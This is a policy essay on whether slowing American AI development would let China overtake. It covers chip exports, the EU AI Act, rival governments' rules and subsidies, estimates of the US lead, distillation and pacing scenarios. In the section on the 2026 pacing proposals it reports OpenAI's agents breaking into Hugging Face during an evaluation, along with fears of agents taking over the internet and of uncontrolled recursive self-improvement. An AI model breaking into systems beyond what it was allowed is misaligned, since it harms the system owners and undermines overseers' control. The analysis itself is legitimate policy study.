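An American pause on AI development would not by itself cut Chinese companies off from foreign chips, so it would not create the fear of losing access that helped Huawei find customers. If American AI models stopped improving, Chinese ones might gain customers. In Brander and Spencer's model, a firm expands to serve such customers without any subsidy.

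The chip case suggests that new spending on factories would produce results too late to exploit a short pause. Twelve years after the Big Fund began, China still cannot make the most advanced chips. The Chinese government could get results sooner by directing existing chips to its best laboratories or buying more from abroad.

During a pause, American export policy would matter more than Chinese subsidies. McGuire estimates that selling China three million H200s in one year would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. If American laboratories stopped buying chips during a pause, Nvidia would have a strong incentive to look for other customers. If the United States paused AI development and also relaxed its chip controls, it could speed up China's progress far more than the Big Fund has.

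China might not take the chips. McGuire thought China had refused the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips, but Beijing then restricted the H200 as well. It may still be bargaining, or it may value independence more than faster progress in AI. A government determined to overtake during a pause would probably buy every chip it could, so Beijing's restrictions in 2026 are some evidence that it does not put the AI race above everything else. However, the United States was not pausing then, and a real chance to take the lead could change Beijing's priorities.

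## Europe's AI Act and the governments offering lighter rules and public money

The European Union's AI Act limits what companies may sell or use in Europe, but it does not stop anyone from developing AI. Since the EU proposed it in 2021, other governments have offered AI companies lighter rules, public money or both. Britain came closest to treating Europe's rules as a competitive opportunity, while the others mostly had different reasons. Europe was short of capital and computing power long before the Act.

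### What the Act restricts

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the AI Act's proposal to April 2021 and its entry into force to August 2024. The Act's rules apply in stages, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) list the current dates.

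| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Labels for deepfakes, and notices that a user is talking to AI | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
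| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The rules for general-purpose models matter most for frontier AI. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of these models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, report incidents, maintain cybersecurity, and assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

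The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine for these developers at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher amount once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

None of these duties limits how fast a company develops AI, whereas pacing would slow the research. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A laboratory in Paris could therefore train a much larger model without approval under the Act, although using it inside the company might already count as putting it into service.

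The Act also covers foreign companies that sell in Europe. A London company with French customers has the same duties as a Paris company unless it gives up those customers. By contrast, data-centre companies could avoid Singapore's moratorium by building in Johor and still serve Singapore. A government competing with Europe for AI companies can spare them a second set of rules, but it cannot exempt them from the Act while they sell in Europe.

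### Britain after Brexit

In a 2022 policy paper, the British government promised the "most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world", The Next Web (2023) reported while the EU was still negotiating its Act. In March 2023, Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, published the full plan, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them without a new law.

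In the foreword, the minister, Michelle Donelan, wrote that "having exited the European Union we are free" to choose rules that would make Britain an AI superpower. She also expected the approach to be a strong incentive for foreign AI companies to set up in Britain. The paper comes no closer than this to describing Europe's rules as an opportunity for Britain. Her remarks fit the politics of the time, when the Conservative government promoted divergence from Brussels as a benefit of Brexit, according to Science|Business.

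That same month, the UK government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), led by the chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, gave a different reason for hurrying. It described a "12-to-24-month window" in which Britain could become one of the best places to build AI companies, and said the window was short because other countries were moving faster to offer clear and friendly rules. The passage does not mention any rival slowing down.

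Britain's spending on AI does not suggest a government rushing to exploit an opening either, and a change of government at home affected it more than anything in Brussels. Donelan listed about £1 billion in recent announcements, of which £900 million was for computing, including a very large new supercomputer. In August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force, a new Labour government shelved the supercomputer and other computing plans because its predecessor had not budgeted for them. It revived the supercomputer in 2025 with £750 million.

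Labour's own programme was larger. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025), then prime minister, promised to increase public computing twentyfold, speed up planning and grid connections for data centres, and be the "best state partner" for frontier AI companies. He said Britain would "go our own way" on regulation, testing AI before regulating it. He rejected both the American and the European path in a newspaper article quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *British PM vows AI will usher in ‘golden age’*.

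By January 2026 the UK government had committed £2 billion to computing and up to £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). It had also doubled the resources of a taskforce that recruits foreign talent, and researchers in fields such as AI could have their visa fees reimbursed. The government could have done all of this simply to grow its AI industry, regardless of what Europe did.

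### Japan, South Korea, the United States and the Gulf

Other governments combined rules and money in very different ways.

| Government | Rules | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | A 2025 law asks companies to cooperate with the government, without fines | More than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030 |
| South Korea | A law in force since January 2026 requires labelling, risk management and safety duties for the largest models | A 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) fund over five years, half of it private, with about 30 trillion won for AI |
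| United States | The July 2025 AI Action Plan tells agencies to remove rules that hinder AI | No budget of its own |
| Gulf states | No general AI law in 2025 | State-backed companies, including the builder of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia's Humain |

None of these laws and plans presents Europe's restrictions as an opportunity. Japan's government worried that the country was slow to develop and use AI. It announced its 10 trillion yen six months before parliament passed the law, and much of that money was for chip factories, which the AI Act does not regulate.

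South Korea partly followed Europe. Its law also singles out risky uses and very large models, although its threshold for the largest models is ten times as high as the EU's. Like the countries that wrote their own safety rules after the American pause on recombinant DNA, Korea wrote its own rules for AI, but it also spent heavily on the technology.

The American plan names China as the rival. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Trump had replaced Biden's executive order on AI safety six months earlier with one that made "global AI dominance" national policy. To discourage restrictions at home, the plan also directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award funding, so that less money goes to states with burdensome ones.

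The United States also wanted Europe to loosen its rules. Vice President Vance told European leaders in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe, so relaxing it would help them more than keeping it would. This gave the United States a reason to press for looser rules, whereas a government that hoped to gain from Europe's restraint would have had reason to keep quiet. The incentive to press for looser rules would be much weaker if Europe had paused its own AI development and left American companies free to sell there.

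The Gulf states' main attractions were cheap energy, abundant capital and, from May 2025, better access to American chips. They also invested in Europe. In February 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to finance an AI data-centre campus in France worth €30–50 billion. This was a large part of the roughly €110 billion of investment pledges that President Macron announced at an AI summit that month.

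Companies sometimes start these contests. The AI Now Institute argues that since the mid-2010s, American companies have used talk of a race with China to resist regulation, including a federal privacy law and antitrust reforms. OpenAI has reportedly threatened to relocate if the American government does not give it enough support. A company can make that threat even if no country has restricted AI.

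### Did companies or products leave Europe?

Some figures suggest Britain's approach worked. Investors put a record £2.9 billion into British AI companies in 2024, according to UKTN (2025). The National (2026) reports that Anthropic plans London offices for 800 employees and that OpenAI is doubling its London staff from 200. A speaker quoted in City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* says Britain's laissez-faire approach "is seen to have attracted investment".

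But Britain was ahead of its neighbours before the Act existed. DSIT's 2023 paper says the country had a third of Europe's AI companies, twice as many as any other European country. Investment in AI was also rising nearly everywhere in 2024. A better test would be to check whether Britain's share of European investment rose more in AI than in other software, much as Furman and colleagues compared stem cells with RNA interference. Without such a comparison, the record total is almost no evidence of the Act's effect.

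Light rules also failed to give companies certainty. *Businesses shy of investing told UK regulators will harness AI* (Hersey, 2025) reports that a 2024 survey of the British AI sector found persistent concern about unclear regulation. Companies may prefer a strict rule they understand to a mild one that could change, as stem-cell scientists did in Britain and Singapore.

AI companies have also kept investing inside the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose Paris and Munich for new offices after the Act came into force. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. There is no sign of a rush to leave, though the companies might have invested more without the Act.

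Product delays are clearer evidence that European regulation has some effect. Apple released its AI features on iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU six months later, in April 2025. Meta released its assistant in Britain in October 2024 and in the EU five months later, in March 2025.

The AI Act was probably not the main reason the two products reached Europe late. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta's troubles were with data protection. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, after both products had arrived. The companies may have held back partly because they expected the Act, just as the prospect of a limit seems to have discouraged American stem-cell scientists before Bush announced one. But development continued and European customers got the products later, so rivals gained little.

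Europe's lack of large AI companies has causes older than the AI Act. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi found that nearly 30 percent of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Most of that period came before the Commission proposed the Act. Draghi blamed regulation, but he also blamed a shortage of venture capital and a divided market, and repealing the Act would fix neither of those.

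### Europe adds money and postpones some rules

Europe responded with subsidies of its own, to keep up with accelerating rivals rather than to exploit a pause. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, which includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. The Commission had already adapted some of its scientific supercomputers for training AI models. The AI Now Institute judges that European spending is still very small compared with private investment in the United States.

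In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the rules for high-risk uses. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes her as saying, "This is not about backing down from the rules." The article also mentions lobbying by American and European technology companies and complaints from Washington.

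The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June 2026 as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. The Council, which represents national governments, approved the law two weeks later. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk uses would have applied.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe and traces it partly to Draghi's report. But the law is also one of the Commission's ten packages for simplifying EU law, which cover subjects including farming, chemicals and defence, so competition in AI cannot fully explain it. The unfinished standards would have been a problem even if no other government had tried to attract AI companies.

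The EU also left the duties for general-purpose models and their original dates unchanged, though these were the rules that a frontier race gave it most reason to weaken. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the amendment "far from a regulatory pause" and notes that it gave more power to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The office can now impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for continuing infringements. The amendment also added the ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent.

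Critics of the Act think the EU changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time. The requirements for high-risk systems are still due to take effect in December 2027, mostly unchanged, though the EU could postpone them again.

The AI Office quickly began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security and outside testing, and Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models received it. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material.

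The EU AI Office may lack the resources to follow up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If Europe barely enforces its stricter rules, other countries gain less by offering lighter ones.

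### Do lighter rules mean less care?

Britain courted AI companies and also set up a state institute to test their models. The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, eight months after the pro-innovation paper. In its response to comments on that paper, DSIT called the institute the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world. Labour kept the institute, renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it £240 million in 2025, about an eighth of what the government has committed to computing. By January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models.

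The British institute has experts but no legal authority, which leaves it dependent on companies' cooperation. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, gain access to models and require a company to reduce a risk, though it may have too few experts.

Public testing is also different from safety effort by the developer. If the institute finds a dangerous flaw, the developer takes more care when it delays the model to fix it, but if it releases the model on schedule, the test has only informed people about the risk. A count of 30 tested models does not distinguish between these outcomes.

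Starmer's promise to test AI before regulating it could be read as caution or as a reason to put off a law indefinitely. Britain still had no dedicated AI law by December 2026, although Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, had proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

South Korea paired its subsidies with binding duties, but the fines for breaking them are small. The maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In Europe, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million, hundreds of times higher. A large company might still obey the Korean law to protect its reputation or keep its access to public money. The government could strengthen the second motive by making compliance a condition of its investments.

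The United States relaxed its rules most openly, when Trump repealed Biden's order, but the 2025 AI Action Plan still calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for testing frontier models for national security risks. The Trump administration also kept the American counterpart of Britain's institute, though it removed "safety" from the name. Washington demanded less of developers, but it cited competition with China as the reason, so the change is not evidence that Europe's restraint made the United States less careful.

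## The 2026 proposals to slow American AI and whether China would overtake

Europe's AI Act exempts research, but in September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for slowing it, without stopping it completely. American politicians rejected the idea, largely because even a slowdown would give China a chance to catch up.

### What the proposals would do

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started the debate with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason for slowing down is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. His second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire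 internet.

The essay proposes three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier AI company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

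Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei would let companies go on training models, and hopes to gain a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. But in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, he writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. He therefore also backs restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

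Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed and said OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*), which would delay releases rather than pace development.

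Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explains that these tools include ways for companies to prove they are keeping their promises, and that the science of providing such proof is at an early stage. Because the statement calls for the means to slow development, its signatories do not necessarily think those means should be used now.

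In November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI far beyond human ability, along with systems that show certain early signs of it, according to a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason. Congress has not passed it. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

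### Official replies, and whether any came with money

President Trump and Speaker Johnson both rejected a slowdown by pointing to China. On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord can't be enforced in court.

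The accord resembles Amodei's first step but leaves out the second. It sets no limit on speed, and at the signing Trump again spoke of a race with a single winner. Leicht and Singer also warn that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop companies from agreeing to slow down.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this is partly because China fiercely opposes American attempts to contain its economy, and that China may change its position if its companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The two governments have agreed on one modest measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

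Burnham's office said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the Manchester Compact, a proposed set of shared rules on disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and human oversight. Britain did not present an American slowdown as an opening for its own companies.

None of these replies came with a promise of public money. China's big commitments to chips in 2024 and 2025 came before Amodei's essay, so they cannot be responses to it. The lack of a promise is only weak evidence that Beijing would not invest opportunistically, because the United States has not slowed down, and a government that planned to exploit a slowdown would have good reason to keep quiet until one began.

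### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, then measures how long Chinese models take to match a score an American model has already reached. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps between four and 14 months, and every model at the frontier has been American.

Most other estimates are close to this, but they do not all show the same trend. Britain's AI Security Institute compared Chinese models that anyone can download with the best closed models, and in mid-2026 put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could widen to nine months as Chinese companies lost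 access to rented chips and to American models' outputs.

An index built from many tests is a safer guide to the overall lead than a single test, which can suggest that China has closed the gap. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, briefly led a popular ranking of coding ability. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that this test is only one measure of cybersecurity skill.

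Epoch AI dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often withhold their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The two months are the author's personal estimate and bring the lead to about nine months.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time China will need to reach the current American level. The second period depends on China's future rate of progress, which a slowdown in the United States might change.

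The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, instead estimated the lead from compute. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from the finding that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

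### Three compute ratios

Writers on pacing also give American advantages of 9 to 1 and 3.5 to 1. The three ratios measure different things and imply very different leads.

| American advantage | What it compares | Lead it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Leading American laboratories and leading Chinese ones, including chips the Chinese rent abroad | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | All AI compute in each country | 10 months |
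| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart | 6 months |

The first ratio is IFP's and the other two are from Parrack. The leads for 9 to 1 and 3.5 to 1 are extrapolated from IFP's calculation that 16 times the compute, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, which is 3.25 months per doubling. Others think the same compute advantage gives a longer lead. Astral Codex Ten equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years, whereas IFP's rate would give 11 months.

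The ratios are not fully consistent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio between the two countries at 16 to 1, compared with Parrack's 9 to 1. It also counts six leading AI companies in China. If a typical American company had 3.5 times the compute of each, the United States would need about 27 such companies to reach 16 to 1, far more than it has. Parrack's Chinese laboratory may be unusually well supplied, or the two estimates may count different chips.

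The estimate of what China gains from copying depends heavily on the choice of ratio. If the gap between single laboratories determines the lead, compute alone explains about six months of it, close to the seven that Epoch AI measures. Copying would then appear to have gained China almost nothing.

### What drafting is worth

Other evidence does suggest that copying helps. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, describes an experiment in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the Chinese company DeepSeek's best model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Copying could save a lot of compute, because American companies now spend over half of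 theirs on training models by trial and error, and a model that imitates the result can skip much of that.

Saif Khan estimates in the same article that the gap could almost double without distillation. That agrees with IFP's figure but is hardly independent confirmation, since Khan has also written for IFP.

Drafting behind a leader includes more than copying its outputs. Once the leader shows that something works, others know it is worth trying. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. For such reasons, ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from drafting in total.

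American companies are now trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early results show copiers collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, though it expects them to find ways around its measures. Stopping the copying would increase the American lead. China would then lose less from an American slowdown, although its researchers would still be deprived of proven ideas.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he did so partly because copying can narrow a gap but seldom lets the copier get ahead. Zhang reportedly also wanted to avoid angering the White House. If other companies follow ByteDance, China's dependence on American models will become a less reliable protection for the United States, because more of China's progress will come from its own research.

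### Scenario one: a cap on research compute

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, since extra experiments and AI researchers bring diminishing returns. On this estimate, research speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute. If the American government limited laboratories to half of the compute they would otherwise use for research, American research would therefore run at about 71 percent of its normal speed.

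Chinese laboratories must normally advance about as fast as American ones, since the gap has stayed near seven months. If American laboratories do their own research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese laboratories do theirs, then nearly half of Chinese speed comes from another source, and drafting is the obvious candidate. In this scenario, progress from drafting slows when the Americans slow down.

The results below come from applying the overtaking formula (lead divided by the difference in speeds) to a starting lead of nine months. "Time gained" is how much later the United States reaches a given level of AI because of the cap, measured when China draws level. The last two columns assume that state funding makes Chinese laboratories 25 percent faster.

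| Share of Chinese speed from drafting | China draws level | Time gained | China draws level, with funding | Time gained, with funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 61 months | 18 months | 25 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | 41 months | 12 months | 20 months | 6 months |
| None | 31 months | 9 months | 17 months | 5 months |

Without extra Chinese funding, the United States could gain the year that Amodei hopes for and still be level or ahead, provided at least a quarter of China's speed comes from drafting. With the extra funding, the United States could not do this, however much drafting contributes. The argument over pacing therefore depends at least as much on how fast China could increase its research as on how much it copies.

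The same funding would help China even if the United States did not slow down. If Chinese laboratories were 25 percent faster, they would close a nine-month gap in 36 months. In the first row, the cap therefore brings the crossing forward by 11 months, from 36 to 25, and the rest of China's gain comes from the funding.

An increase of 25 percent would also be hard to achieve. Under the square-root rule, it would take 56 percent more research compute, and China's factories are already short of memory and of capacity for advanced chips. The government could reach that increase sooner by taking chips from companies that serve customers and giving them to research laboratories, but users would then notice slower or scarcer services.

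In two other cases, China never catches up. In the first, American companies stop the copying completely before the cap begins, and nothing replaces it. Chinese laboratories might then fall to about 53 percent of American speed, and even the slowed American companies would pull away. In the second, compute determines how advanced a country's models are, as in IFP's estimate, rather than how fast they improve. Halving American compute would then shorten the American lead once, by 3.25 months, and it would then stay at almost six months.

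ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits of this kind would use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it. This assumes that the cap rises as the industry grows. A cap fixed in 2026 would become stricter every year as Chinese companies added chips, turning a temporary slowdown into a permanent one.

### Scenario two: a six-month delay in releases

The second policy, which is close to Musk's suggestion, lets laboratories continue at full speed but requires them to test each new model for an extra six months before release. The best American model available to the public doesn't improve for six months, after which releases resume, each six months later than it would have been.

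Chinese laboratories start seven months behind the public frontier. At their normal speed they would match it in seven months, a month after the next American release. If state funding made them 25 percent faster, they would need 5.6 months, and a Chinese model would be the best on the market for about 12 days before that release. That could produce alarming headlines in Washington, although the Americans' unreleased models would still be more than seven months ahead.

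Drafting makes even a brief Chinese lead unlikely. If drafting accounts for half of Chinese laboratories' progress and stops when American releases stop, those laboratories would advance three months during the delay instead of six. They would still be four months behind the public American models, and the true gap, which includes unreleased models, would grow from nine months to 12. The effect would probably be smaller at first, because they could keep copying older American models for a while. ChinaTalk also argues that a delay would preserve the true lead and might even widen it.

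A release delay is therefore much safer for a country whose main worry is China, but it does much less about the dangers that started the debate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an OpenAI evaluation, and longer testing does not stop a model from causing harm before its release. A delay also does not slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

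American companies would also lose sales during the delay. ChinaTalk argues that those sales would not necessarily go to Chinese laboratories, since customers can keep using existing American models.

### Seventeen times the compute

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, makes the stronger claim that if China put half of its compute into research, American laboratories could match that amount. The United States would then have about 17 times as much compute left as China for deploying AI.

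The arithmetic is correct given its assumptions. If China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 for research, China has 0.5 left and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

But this counts American research only once. Several American companies compete at the frontier, and Parrack writes of each of them matching China. If five did so, they would use 2.5 units in total and leave 6.5, or 13 times China's remainder. The multiple also depends on how much of its compute China puts into research. If China put in only a quarter, matching that would leave America with 8.75 units, about 12 times China's 0.75. The basic point holds in all of these cases, since even an American research effort with twice the compute of China's would leave 16 times as much for other uses.

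A bigger difficulty is that Chinese laboratories would catch up even if both countries used the same amount of compute for research, because they would still be copying American ideas, while the United States, as the leader, would have no one to copy. To keep its lead, the United States would have to spend more than China on research or protect its ideas better.

Spare compute would be useful in any case. Parrack argues that a country with nine times as many AI workers could field several defenders against every AI attacker. The argument is more convincing for tasks that many workers can divide, such as finding and repairing software flaws, than for tasks that only a more capable model can do.

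### Rented chips, stolen models and self-improvement

Chinese companies can get foreign chips by renting or smuggling them. The 16 to 1 ratio already includes rented chips, but nobody can count smuggled chips precisely. If Chinese laboratories doubled their compute by either route, a leading American laboratory would have 1.75 times as much as its Chinese counterpart and would do research only about 1.3 times as fast. It could then give up 43 percent of its compute before losing its advantage, compared with 71 percent now.

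Renting computing power abroad does seem to matter to Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. A government planning to slow its own laboratories would therefore want to block such rentals first. Otherwise its companies' reduced demand for chips might make renting cheaper for their rivals.

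Parrack points out that China could close most of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and that American laboratories are not on course to withstand a determined state. But a laboratory running at full speed is just as exposed as one that has slowed down, and has a more valuable model to steal. Parrack therefore counts theft as a reason for pacing, which would give laboratories time to improve their security. This works only if they use the time to do so. A thief would also still need enough chips to run the model widely and build on it.

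Recursive self-improvement is the most serious of the three objections, because the overtaking formula assumes steady speeds. Suppose AI research becomes three times as fast once a laboratory passes a certain level. If the United States stopped just below that level, China would reach it nine months later at its normal speed. If China then carried on, it would be ahead by nine months of normal progress after three more months. A lead that looked adequate at steady speeds would disappear much faster than the table suggests.

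The American compute advantage might count for more at that stage, since automated researchers need chips to run on. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see good evidence that AI research is becoming automated but say it is less clear how much this will speed up progress. They recommend setting thresholds for severe risk in advance. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the AI it already has. They are still unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, and they also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time.

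### How large a lead is large enough?

Many people who accept pacing in principle want a bigger lead first. Anthropic has argued for a "commanding lead" by 2028 to avoid a neck-and-neck race. Noahpinion adds that China would be more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States were comfortably ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap lets the leader take more care, which partly supports the case for building a lead first.

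Qian doubts that Americans will ever think the lead is large enough. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead how much would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Measured leads do not reassure them, because they can always find another Chinese strength to worry about, such as talent, electricity or data.

Qian's evidence suggests that several of these fears are exaggerated. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and cheap power cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, material.

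According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts." By that reasoning, every month would count just as much with a 15-month lead, and none could ever be used for safety. A government could test its own sincerity by stating in advance how large a lead it would need to begin pacing, such as 12 months, and who would measure it. Neither Amodei's essays nor the White House accord gives such a figure.

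People who fear a sudden acceleration, or who distrust the tests, can reasonably reply to Qian that the margin should be larger than the measured gap. Estimates of the gap range from three to nine months, and Epoch AI's figure has been as high as 14 months. But this uncertainty is a reason to measure the gap better and state a specific margin, and it does not justify an unlimited one.

### Who benefits from talk of a race

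Other critics besides the AI Now Institute say that companies use talk of a race with China to resist regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an early example from 2018, when Facebook was facing calls for regulation after a privacy scandal. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. Military contracts gave companies another reason to use such language. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

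Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, write that almost every serious proposal to limit American AI companies meets the same objection about China. They take the rivalry seriously and say that a world dominated by Chinese AI would be more censored and more closely watched. But they argue that liability, testing and transparency rules can speed up AI adoption by making customers trust it, so a rule that slows a release may still strengthen the industry.

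The 2026 debate does not quite fit the critics' account. Altman had told the Senate in 2025 that regulation should not slow American companies down, but by September 2026 he, Amodei and Musk all publicly supported some form of pacing, while politicians objected that China would win. Politicians may have learned this argument from the companies, but they now make it on their own. Commercial interests are still involved, however. Chip controls and measures against copying would protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, and both Anthropic and xAI were raising large sums or preparing to do so while they called for restraint.

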